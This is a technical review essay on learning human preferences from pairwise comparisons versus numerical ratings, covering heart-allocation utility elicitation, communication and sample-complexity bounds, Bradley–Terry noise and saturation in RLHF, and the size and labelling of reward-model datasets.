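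The US already allocates donor lungs by a weighted score and is considering the same approach for hearts. To help set the weights, officials ask people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, should count for more. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends. Someone may want fewer deaths on the waiting list without knowing how much weight distance should have in a formula. They therefore asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems on six objectives:

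- the average number of life years that a donor heart adds
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive for a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance that a heart travels, where less is better

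In one example, option B adds 0.7 more life years per heart than option A and has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. Option A has 95 more transplants a year and a higher transplant rate in distressed communities (62.6% versus 57.2%). The person can choose either option or answer "too close to call".

### The cost of arbitrary preferences

Suppose we score each objective from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Zilberstein and colleagues scale every profile, or set of scores, so that the squares of the scores add up to 1. If one scaled profile scores higher than another on one objective, it must score lower on a different one, because otherwise the squares of its scores would add up to more than 1. So we can't infer which of two scaled profiles a person prefers if we know only that their utility is monotone, meaning that a higher score never makes an outcome worse.

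Zilberstein and colleagues proved that finding the profile with the highest total utility for two such people takes 2^Ω(d) bits in the worst case, where d is the number of objectives. This holds even if the procedure may fail a third of the time. The proof relies on set disjointness (checking whether two lists share an entry), as does the proof of one of the auction bounds.

With six objectives, the proof uses the 20 profiles that score 1/√3 (about 0.58) on three objectives and 0 on the others. Alice and Bob each have a list of some of these profiles. An outcome is worth 1 to a person if it scores at least as high on every objective as some profile on that person's list, and 0 otherwise. The only scaled profiles worth 1 to a person are the ones on their list, so the highest possible total is 2 if the lists share a profile and at most 1 if they don't.

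Once a procedure has found the best profile, Alice can tell Bob with one more bit whether it satisfies her, and Bob then knows whether the lists share an entry. Finding the best profile can therefore take at most one bit less than solving set disjointness, which needs a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries. With 30 objectives there are 155,117,520 possible entries, as in the auction with 30 items.

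A comparison with three possible answers gives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the number of comparisons must also grow exponentially. For six objectives, this argument shows only that a procedure that never fails needs at least 12 comparisons, which is not many. But the proof also works with any other finite set of scaled profiles, and even two objectives allow infinitely many such profiles. If scores can take any value, no fixed number of comparisons can guarantee the best outcome for two people with arbitrary monotone utilities.

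### Learning six weights

Zilberstein and colleagues therefore assume a linear utility,

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

where the x's are the scores and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. This rules out interactions. An extra life year is worth the same number of percentage points of survival however the system performs on everything else.

Suppose the questioner wants to know the utility of every scaled profile to within ε. On the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights differ so much that no single estimate is accurate enough for any two of them. Each set must produce a different sequence of answers, so with three possible answers to each question, the questioner needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons. With six objectives and ε = 0.05, that is about 14 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Allowing every pair of objectives to interact would add 15 weights and raise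 this to about 55.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) derives a similar bound for a different problem. N people and AI systems exchange messages until their expectations about each of M objectives probably agree to within ε. In the worst case, this takes at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits. The bound is proportional to M, as in the linear case, because the objectives are separate tasks that don't interact. Nayebi concludes that people need to agree on a small list of values for AI systems. The bound supports this if the full list would be exponentially long, but doubling a short list only doubles the bound.

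Ge and colleagues had already used binary search to come close to the linear lower bound. To learn how someone weighs survival against life years, a questioner might ask whether 10 percentage points of survival are worth more than one life year, then try 5 or 20 points depending on the answer. Doing this for each weight takes O(m log(√m/ε)) comparisons for m objectives, or about 25 for six objectives and ε = 0.05.

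A single wrong answer sends this search into the wrong half of the range. Ge and colleagues propose repeating every question and taking the majority answer. If people choose the better option 60% of the time when the two options differ by the smallest amount that matters, the formula calls for about 2,500 repeats of each question to be 95% sure of the result, and real people would remember their earlier answers.

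Zilberstein and colleagues' method has two phases:

1. **Cutting planes.** The method keeps track of every set of weights that is consistent with the answers so far. It picks a point near the middle of this region and constructs two profiles that would be equally good under those weights. Whichever one the person prefers, the answer cuts off a large part of the region. This phase lasts for at most 30 questions.
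2. **Sieving.** The method sorts random samples from a grid of millions of scaled profiles and discards those that cannot be the best, as Cohen-Addad and colleagues do. The cuts from the first phase let it discard more. A person's favourite scaled profile has scores proportional to that person's weights, so finding it reveals the weights.

With cutting planes alone, the number of questions has no limit known in advance, and the search can stall before it reaches high precision. Adding sieving limits the expected number of comparisons to O(d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))), plus those in the first phase. For six objectives and ε = 0.05, this formula gives more than 900 if the constant factor is 1.

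Simulated respondents needed to answer far fewer questions. When their answers had no errors, the combined method asked fewer questions than either phase alone and about as many as Ge and colleagues' binary search. When the simulation added random errors to the answers, the combined method's estimates had 30% less error than the binary search's. At a noise level of 0.1, the combined method's error stayed below 0.35, although the target was 0.05.

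### What 26 people answered

Zilberstein and colleagues shared their survey with academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, 14 of them with doctorates. Another 22 gave up, after 8.3 questions on average. Those who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. Their weights varied considerably:

| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
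| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The average weights served as the group's utility. This average depends on putting everyone's weights on the same scale, a choice that comparisons alone cannot justify.

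Each person then answered ten random questions that the method had not used for learning. The person's linear utility predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. Accuracy rises to 93.6% if wrong predictions count as correct when the two predicted utilities differ by at most 0.1. That margin is generous, since the group's utility is only 0.13 higher for the best policy that Zilberstein and colleagues developed than for current US policy.

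Half of the participants also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations, along with the earlier answers, to three language models (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and a small Mistral model) and had them predict the held-out answers. The models got between 64.6% and 73.1% right. Given the linear utility's weights and prediction as well, the best of them reached 79.2%. The linear utility alone got 82.3% for the same 13 people. That difference is only four of 130 answers, so the linear utility may not really be better, but the explanations didn't help these models beat it.

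### Interactions the questions could miss

The wrong predictions may come from interactions, or from people answering inconsistently. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people chose between kidney patients and changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time. Even a perfect model of someone's preferences would predict some answers like these incorrectly.

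Some evidence suggests that people don't think linearly about transplants. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and found that ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules for features of the patients. A linear utility can't represent a threshold on one feature, even though such a threshold isn't an interaction between features. However, preferences about national averages may be simpler than preferences about individual patients.

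The scaling of the profiles can also hide interactions completely. Suppose there are two objectives with scores x and y. One person's utility is x + y. Another's is xy, so neither objective is worth anything to them without the other. For scaled profiles, x² + y² = 1, and therefore

(x + y)² = 1 + 2xy

The two people rank all scaled profiles in the same order, so they give the same answer to every comparison between scaled profiles, but they can disagree about other profiles. The first person prefers scores of 0.9 and 0.1 to two scores of 0.45 because their sum is higher (1.0 versus 0.9). The second prefers the two scores of 0.45 because their product is higher (0.20 versus 0.09). With six objectives, a linear utility with equal weights also ranks scaled profiles in the same order as the sum of all 15 pairwise products, which consists entirely of interactions.

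If the held-out questions also used scaled profiles, a linear utility could predict every answer and still be wrong about real policies, whose scores are not scaled this way. The squared scores add up to about 1.5 for current US policy and 1.8 for the optimised policy of Zilberstein and colleagues, using their ranges for the six objectives.

Most of the questions also compared similar profiles. In the first phase, the two options were usually 0.3 apart, while the most different scaled profiles are 1.41 apart. Many curved utility functions are nearly linear over such a short distance. A direct test for interactions would use unscaled profiles that differ more widely and check whether adding the 15 pairwise terms improves the predictions. This test would probably take more than 40 answers per person.

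### From weights to a policy

To turn the average weights into a policy, Zilberstein and colleagues first computed the best possible allocation of the hearts that became available from January to March 2019, using full knowledge of what happened later. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge. In simulations based on the rest of 2019, they compared it with current policy, a greedy policy that always chooses the patient with the most life years to gain, and the best allocation in hindsight:

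| | Current | Greedy | Optimised | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplants within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
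| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Learned utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio (share of hindsight utility) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratios depend on which outcome has a utility of zero, which comparisons cannot determine. Adding 0.5 to every utility would raise the ratio from 0.66 to 0.84 for current policy and from 0.95 to 0.97 for the optimised policy. The relative sizes of the gaps would not change. The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap between current policy and hindsight, and the greedy policy, which needs no information about anyone's preferences, closes 77%.

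Interactions between objectives could hardly change the conclusion about current policy. The optimised policy does better on every objective except distance, so under any monotone utility the only possible reason to prefer current policy is that the optimised one moves hearts another 121 miles on average.

The choice between the optimised and greedy policies is much less certain. The greedy policy adds slightly more life years and provides slightly more transplants within a year, but the optimised policy has higher transplant rates for both disadvantaged groups. Their learned utilities differ by only 0.011, and on the held-out questions, about two-thirds of the linear utility's errors were on pairs it scored within 0.1 of each other. It would be safer to show people the results of both policies and ask which they prefer.

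## Noisy comparisons as measurements of reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, wrong answers are useful because their frequency shows how far apart two outcomes are in reward, whereas in most of the methods described so far they can only do harm.

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have rewards of either 1, 0.9 and 0 or 1, 0.1 and 0. Error-free comparisons give the order A, B, C in both cases. That order is enough for a developer who can train a policy to produce A every time. But it isn't enough to choose between a policy that always produces B and one that produces A or C with equal probability. The second policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so always producing B is better in the first case and worse in the second.

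Training a language model involves similar trade-offs. The model generates its responses partly at random, and a change that improves responses to some prompts may worsen responses to others. Whether the change is worth making depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, which a ranking of the responses to each prompt doesn't show.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, B beats C 71% of the time in the first case and 52.5% in the second. About 70 answers to this one question are enough to tell the two cases apart with 95% confidence. A single exact value query about B would also tell them apart.

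### From frequencies to gaps

If p is the probability that a rater chooses B over C, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

r(B) − r(C) = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) gives a way to estimate this gap without estimating p first. The questioner asks about the same pair until the answer changes. If the first k answers all favour B and the next favours C, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If the run favours C instead, the estimate is the negative of this sum. Five answers for B followed by one for C give an estimate of 2.28.

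One such estimate is very rough, but the average of many estimates approaches the true gap. The estimate includes the term 1/m only if the first m answers agree, which happens with probability p^m for B and (1 − p)^m for C. Summing p^m/m over all m gives −ln(1 − p), and the terms for C give −ln p. Their difference is the formula above. Without noise, the answer would never change and the questioner would never get an estimate.

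Too much noise is also a problem because it makes every comparison close to a coin toss. According to Chayti and colleagues' formula for the information in one answer, a gap of a given size is easiest to measure when the better option wins about 92% of the time. If the goal is just a ranking, noise only makes it harder to learn. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that the number of answers needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the variance of the noise, even if each answer ranks all the options.

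The noise also sets the unit of measurement, so a rater who answers less consistently will seem to have smaller gaps between rewards. This doesn't affect the choice between B and the coin toss, since multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is better. But if a mediator adds up two people's rewards, the more consistent person will count for more. Comparisons can reveal the size of a gap only if the errors depend on it, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that an inattentive rater's answer may carry no information about the gap.

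### When the form of the noise is unknown

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) asked what a developer must know about the noise. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward, and replaced the rewards with comparisons. A link function converts the gap between two options' rewards into the probability that one beats the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, this function is the S-shaped logistic curve.

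They proved two impossibility results. First, the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link function has no slope, as when it jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero. Comparisons are then error-free, and the proof uses a lottery much like the one above.

The second result is that the developer must know the link function. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 90.3% of the time. With a logistic link, rewards of 0.847 for A, 0 for B and −1.386 for C fit these frequencies. With a link made of straight segments, rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 fit them equally well. The two sets disagree about whether B is better than a lottery that gives A with a 61% chance and C otherwise. (The printed proof has these odds reversed.) The lottery is worth −0.024 under the first set, which is less than B, and 0.005 under the second, which is more. The developer cannot tell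 which set is right from further answers about these three options.

In this example, the two links favour different policies only if the chance of A is between 60% and 62%. But the sizes of the gaps always depend partly on the assumed link function, and an error in that assumption will distort them however much data the developer collects.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

If the developer knows the link function and it slopes upwards over the whole range of possible gaps, comparisons can stand in for rewards. Wang and colleagues designed an interface that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn from them, provided the algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards. The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions, one of which is correct, and a single reference behaviour, which a random policy produces. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new behaviour,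 the interface does the following:

1. If it has already given a reward for this behaviour, it returns the same number.
2. If not, it checks how much better or worse than the reference the behaviour is according to each remaining candidate. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns the answer from any one of them without asking a person.
3. If they disagree, it asks people to compare the behaviour with the reference many times. It then uses the link function to convert the share of wins into a gap, and returns that gap as the reward.
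4. It discards the candidates that fit the measured gaps poorly.

All these rewards are relative to the reference behaviour, but this doesn't change which policy is best. People answer questions only when the candidates disagree, so the number of comparisons does not grow with the length of training. A developer could instead learn the whole reward function before training the policy, but would need a set of behaviours that already covers everything the policy might try.

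The number of comparisons is at most on the order of

d² / (α² g²)

apart from logarithmic factors. The symbols have the following meanings:

- g is the largest error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate and still find a good enough policy.
- α is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible gaps.
- d is the eluder dimension of the candidate reward functions. This is the length of the longest list of behaviours on which a learner can keep being surprised, in the sense that two candidates that nearly agree on all the earlier behaviours can still clearly disagree on the next.

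One factor of d comes from the number of behaviours people must judge, and the other from the number of times they compare each one with the reference. The α² appears because an error in the observed share of wins can cause an error up to 1/α times as large in the gap, and the number of answers needed grows with the square of the precision.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of weights plus one, apart from a logarithmic factor. A reward with pairwise interactions over 20 features is a weighted sum with 210 weights, so d is about 211, which is also the number of exact value queries that determine such a reward. The comparison bound contains d², which is about 44,500. With interactions among up to k of n features, d² grows as n^(2k), and with arbitrary interactions over 20 features, d² is about a trillion.

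The other factors make the bound larger still. For the 20 features, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, it is about 115 million comparisons if the constant factor is 1. This guarantee covers every behaviour the policy might produce. Predicting typical gaps in reward takes far fewer comparisons. Liu and colleagues note that fitting a linear reward under the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on feature differences. By the standard formula for the error of such a regression, about 107,000 comparisons would bring the typical error down to 0.1 on pairs like those in the data.

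The exact power of d depends on the method. For rewards that depend on a whole sequence of actions, the number of comparisons needed in one application of the interface grows as d³. Wang and colleagues rewrote the learning algorithm itself and reduced this to d times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. For weighted sums, that logarithm is roughly proportional to d.

### The cost of large gaps

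The logistic curve flattens out as the gap grows. If one response wins 99.3% of the time and another wins 99.9% of the time against the same opponent, their rewards differ by about 2, but a rater's answers will look almost the same. This is called saturation. The table shows how it affects the number of answers needed to measure a gap with a standard error of 0.5:

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Slope | Answers needed | Increase in a 1/slope² bound |
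|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 | 31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 | about 1,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 | about 30 million |

Compared with a gap near 0, a gap of 5 multiplies the bound of Wang and colleagues by about 1,400, but the number of answers needed rises only about 38-fold. Chayti and colleagues note that the information in one comparison falls with the slope rather than with its square. When one response nearly always wins, its share of wins varies less from sample to sample, which partly offsets the flatter slope. A bound that assumes the greatest variation at every gap therefore overstates how much the number of answers grows.

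The bound is also pessimistic because it uses α, the smallest slope anywhere in the range, even if most questions involve small gaps. The possible gap in total reward grows with the number of steps in a task, so α can shrink exponentially. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a better analysis could use the slopes at the gaps that actually arise.

### Choosing what to compare with

Much of the increase in answers needed because of saturation comes from comparing good responses with bad ones. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses. Suppose their rewards are 10, 8 and 0. In a direct comparison, the best response beats the second-best 88% of the time, so a majority of three answers identifies it with 96% probability. If the developer only compares each of these two with the worst response,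 the best wins 99.995% of the time and the second-best wins 99.97% of the time, and it takes tens of thousands of answers to tell which is better.

Li and Yan used this kind of example to prove that if a method always takes one response from a fixed, poor policy, it can keep choosing badly for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Wang and colleagues' interface also uses a fixed reference, taken from a random policy.

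Another example has no saturation. One response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. An existing method called VPO favours responses whose advantage over the good one is uncertain, but it draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy. It can therefore end up repeatedly comparing the two bad responses with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty that made it favour them. With a maximum reward of 1 and a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, there is at least a 16% chance that VPO makes no real progress for more than 11,000 rounds. This lower bound is proved only for VPO. Comparing the good response with each of the bad ones a few dozen times would be enough to tell which is best.

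A developer can avoid the problem by improving the comparison policy in stages, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Their method first trains a policy to win as often as possible against the starting model. Even if saturation makes it hard to tell which winning responses are best, a policy that wins clearly more than half the time must have a higher reward than its opponent by at least some constant. That policy becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats. After about R stages, where R is the range of the rewards, the opponent is close to the best policy and comparisons against it are informative again.

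Chen and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons grows at most as R⁷, whereas all earlier bounds grew exponentially with R. The main proof assumes that the probability of each choice is a weighted sum of known features. The result disproves a conjecture that exponential growth might be unavoidable, but its practical value is less clear. All else equal, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21, and at a reward gap of 21 the worse response would win about once in a billion comparisons.

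The choice of opponent made a modest difference in their experiments, which used a reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds of training, a model that learned from pairs of its own latest responses beat the starting model 91.2% of the time. When one response in each pair came from the starting model instead, the trained model won 89.4% of the time.

In later work extending these guarantees, Li and Yan compare responses from the current policy with responses from the previous one. Their bound on the total reward lost during training is polynomial in the range of rewards, but they assume a fixed list of responses with unrelated rewards and no prompts. The bound also contains the square of the number of responses, which is about a trillion if there is one response for each combination of 20 yes/no features.

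*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows any class of reward functions that contains the true one. In each round, the method compares the response that looks best so far with another that has a high estimated reward and whose gap from the first is still uncertain. The main part of the bound grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. Another part is exponential in the range, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so it becomes negligible in a long enough run. For gaps of up to 10, where 1/slope is about 22,000, this could take a very long time.

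Researchers can also avoid the exponential factor by choosing an easier goal. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures how far a policy's win rate, rather than its reward, falls short of the best. In the example with rewards of 10, 8 and 0, always producing the second-best response lowers the reward by 2 but lowers the win rate against the worst response by only about 0.03 percentage points.

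### Whether numbers are better than choices

These improvements concern how many comparisons are needed and don't show that comparisons are as good as value queries. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two directly. For a method that samples responses from its current policy, it proves a bound under the Bradley–Terry model of the same order as the bound for a learner that sees rewards. Both are upper bounds, so the two learners' actual performance could still differ.

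Chayti and colleagues studied how to improve a design with many continuous settings by testing small changes. They proved that when there are enough settings, every method that uses noisy comparisons needs a number of them that grows at least with the square of the number of settings. The best method that uses values needs a number proportional to the number of settings. With 1,000 settings, improving the design therefore takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons as values, if everything else is equal.

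The advantage of values over comparisons depends on a favourable assumption that two readings taken together share the same random disturbance, which nearly cancels when the method subtracts one from the other. The noise in a comparison does not shrink as the two designs become more alike. If a person rated each design separately, with a fresh error each time, the errors would not cancel, and the advantage of values could be much smaller.

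A developer who already has numerical ratings may still do better by using only the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study ratings of several responses to each prompt. They assume that each rating is the sum of noise, a learnable part that depends on the response, and an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt. For example, raters might give low marks to every response to a difficult question.

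Suppose raters score two responses to an easy question, giving 8 points to one of 100 words and 9 points to one of 200 words. They also score two responses to a hard question, giving 3 points to one of 500 words and 4 points to one of 600 words. A straight line fitted to all four ratings slopes downwards, so a model with length as its only input would score shorter responses higher. Within each question, however, the longer response gets one point more. A model fitted to the differences between ratings for the same question learns this, because the effect of the question cancels out.

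Lee and colleagues proved that when the model chooses from a finite list of reward functions, the error from fitting differences shrinks towards zero as the number of prompts grows. Their bound on the error from fitting the ratings directly levels off at a value that depends on how badly the best function on the list fits the ratings. They also constructed a case in which direct fitting does fail. For weighted sums of features, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the bias caused by the prompts, but if the responses to each prompt are similar, the differences may provide little information about the weights.

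The result shows that comparing responses to the same prompt has the advantage of removing the effect of anything that raises or lowers all the ratings for that prompt. It doesn't show that choices contain more information than numbers, because both methods in this study start from numerical ratings.

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that recovering the rankings of K possible solutions to each of a set of problems takes on the order of K log K times as many comparisons as numerical scores. For eight solutions, they put the factor at about 24.

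This result assumes that the learner draws pairs at random, with repeats. To rank eight solutions, it must draw each of the seven pairs of neighbours in the true ranking. Since there are 28 possible pairs, this takes about 73 draws on average, compared with eight scores. If the learner can choose each comparison based on earlier results, merge sort needs at most 17. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that sorting reduces the number of comparisons, but note that developers often collect comparisons in batches, which rules out sorting. But a batch that includes each pair once needs only 28 comparisons.

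The factor also applies only when ranking the solutions takes up most of the data. Learning a reward function that works on new problems requires additional examples, and the bounds for scores and comparisons contain the same term for these. If that term is the largest, scores lose most of their advantage. The proof assumes exact scores and error-free comparisons. In practice, a language model produced the scores, and repeated scores for the same solution had a standard deviation of 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1.

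## Reward models for language models, trained on comparisons or ratings

A text does not come with a list of features the way an auction comes with a list of items. Anyone who wants to score responses must therefore first decide which attributes matter, or leave that to a neural network.

### Attributes of a text

Suppose 30 yes/no attributes describe a response, such as whether it is correct, cites a source, is longer than 200 words or sounds confident. These attributes can interact, as when a confident tone improves a correct answer but makes a wrong one worse. If any number of attributes can interact, all 2^30 combinations (about 1.07 billion) can have unrelated values. If only pairs interact, the reward has 465 weights, 30 for single attributes and 435 for pairs, plus a constant.

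The prompt matters too, since a joke may suit a wedding speech but not an answer about chemotherapy. When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, anything the prompt adds equally to both rewards cancels, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, but interactions between the prompt and the response do not. Ten yes/no attributes of the prompt would add 300 weights, one for each pairing with one of the response's 30 attributes.

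The regression formula that gave 107,000 comparisons for 210 weights can be applied here too. For 30 known attributes, rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.1, it gives:

| Largest interacting group | Weights | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no interactions) | 30 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 465 | 240,000 |
| 3 | 4,525 | 2.3 million |
| No limit | about 1.07 billion | about 550 billion |

These estimates assume that all raters share one utility, that their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the developer knows which attributes each response has.

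### What pretraining contributes

In practice, developers let a pretrained network supply the features. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with a language model that could already summarise Reddit posts. The network turns the prompt and the response into a list of m numbers, h₁ to hₘ, and the output layer that developers add computes the reward:

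r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ

If developers train only this layer, the reward is a weighted sum with m weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a small model in which m is about 512. One of the h's may already represent an interaction, for example by being high only when a response is both confident and wrong. A single weight then captures the interaction, even if it involves ten attributes.

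Developers often train the rest of the network as well, which lets the model represent many more reward functions. But training starts from the pretrained weights, so a modest number of comparisons tends to produce a reward function close to one the network could already express.

The lower bounds apply to every way of processing the answers, so they also hold for pretrained reward models. If a rater's value for each of the 2^30 combinations were an independent random draw, a reward model could do no better than chance on pairs of combinations the rater had never judged, however good its pretraining. Reward models work for real people only to the extent that human preferences follow patterns the network can easily represent. The existence of such patterns is an assumption about people, just as k-additivity is. Formal guarantees need similar assumptions. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling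 Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, derives its sharper bounds by assuming that raters' preferences between responses are usually clear.

Some evidence suggests that preferences have shared structure. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of answers from online forums, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. A model trained on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, correctly predicted 62.8% of the choices people made between chatbot responses. A model trained only on its mathematics board got 62.9% right. If preferences were arbitrary, votes on mathematical answers would not help predict choices about other subjects, although neither model did much better than the 50% expected by chance.

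Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models on 15 million StackExchange pairs before fine-tuning them on other preference data. This helped most when the fine-tuning data was scarce, with gains of over 10% on some tests. More forum data also made the models better at spotting flawed answers, but did not consistently improve their results on tests of subjective preferences. Pretraining may therefore help least with subjective preferences, which are the ones developers most need to ask people about.

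### How many comparisons, and who made them

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots using 700 human comparisons per task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically answered in three to five seconds. The tasks' true rewards were quadratic functions of the features, so they contained no products of more than two features. Stiennon and colleagues needed far more data for summaries and collected 64,832 comparisons.

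In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT using rankings of several responses. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how they turned each ranking into every pairwise comparison it implies. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. Nine responses can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so the 36 comparisons carry less than 19 bits of information. Counting the pairs in a dataset can therefore overestimate how much information its raters gave.

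Much larger collections now exist. The website Arena shows users responses from two unnamed models and asks them to vote for the better one. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported over 82 million votes in *$100M in eight months*. Arena describes this collection as the largest human-preference dataset for AI evaluation. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar service run by the French government. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses votes from HUMAINE, a leaderboard that also records voters' age, country, ethnicity and politics.

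Comparisons of more complicated outcomes are scarcer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a set of votes between whole websites and keeps only votes from users who spent one to ten minutes trying the sites.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled SynPref-40M, the largest of the training datasets, from public sources. People labelled only a small part of it.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of the labels |
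|---|---|---|
| Arena, June 2026 | over 82 million | Website users |
| SynPref-40M, 2025 | 40 million | Mostly AI models |
| WorldPM, 2025 | 15 million | Forum votes on individual answers |
| compar:IA, February 2026 | over 250,000 | Website users, mostly French-speaking |
| HUMAINE | 174,000 | Voters with recorded demographics |
| Arena Webdev Preferences, 2026 | 6,858 | Users who tried both websites |

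By the regression estimate, compar:IA has about enough votes to learn pairwise interactions among 30 known attributes, and Arena has enough for interactions among up to four of them. Even Arena has far too few votes to learn arbitrary interactions, because its 82 million votes involve at most 164 million responses, while the 30 attributes have over a billion combinations. Arena also collects its votes mainly to evaluate models. The French government created compar:IA partly to supply training data, but compar:IA's terms don't allow developers to train on responses from proprietary models.

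Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people check about 80,000 pairs in an initial round, and people and language models shared the labelling of fewer than a million in another stage. Software alone handled the rest, at least 97% of the pairs. It kept a pair's existing label if it matched a reward model's preference, and otherwise usually used language models to choose the label. Smaller datasets also rely heavily on AI labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of a public training mix of 796,391 examples. GPT-4 labelled about 45% of them and people labelled about 34%. The rest are reasoning tasks.

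A language model's answer is direct evidence only of that model's own judgement. It helps with human preferences if the model has already learned them, which is the same kind of assumption as before. Liu, Zeng and colleagues checked several ways of labelling against their most carefully verified human labels:

| Labelling method | Agreement, objective questions | Agreement, subjective questions |
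|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by people and by similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison somewhat favours the last method, because the people who made the reference labels were also allowed to consult language models. Even so, language models alone were worst where there was no objectively right answer.

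Human effort also clearly improved the reward models. In one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In another test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on a model trained on the small initial set.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA had annotators both rate the same responses and choose between them, which makes it possible to compare ratings and choices as training data. For most prompts, three to five annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had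 no overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

All the reward models started from the same language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and learned from the same collection of prompts and responses. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the model should give the better response a higher score. The overall result is the average accuracy across four categories:

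| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Choices only | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a target gap | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

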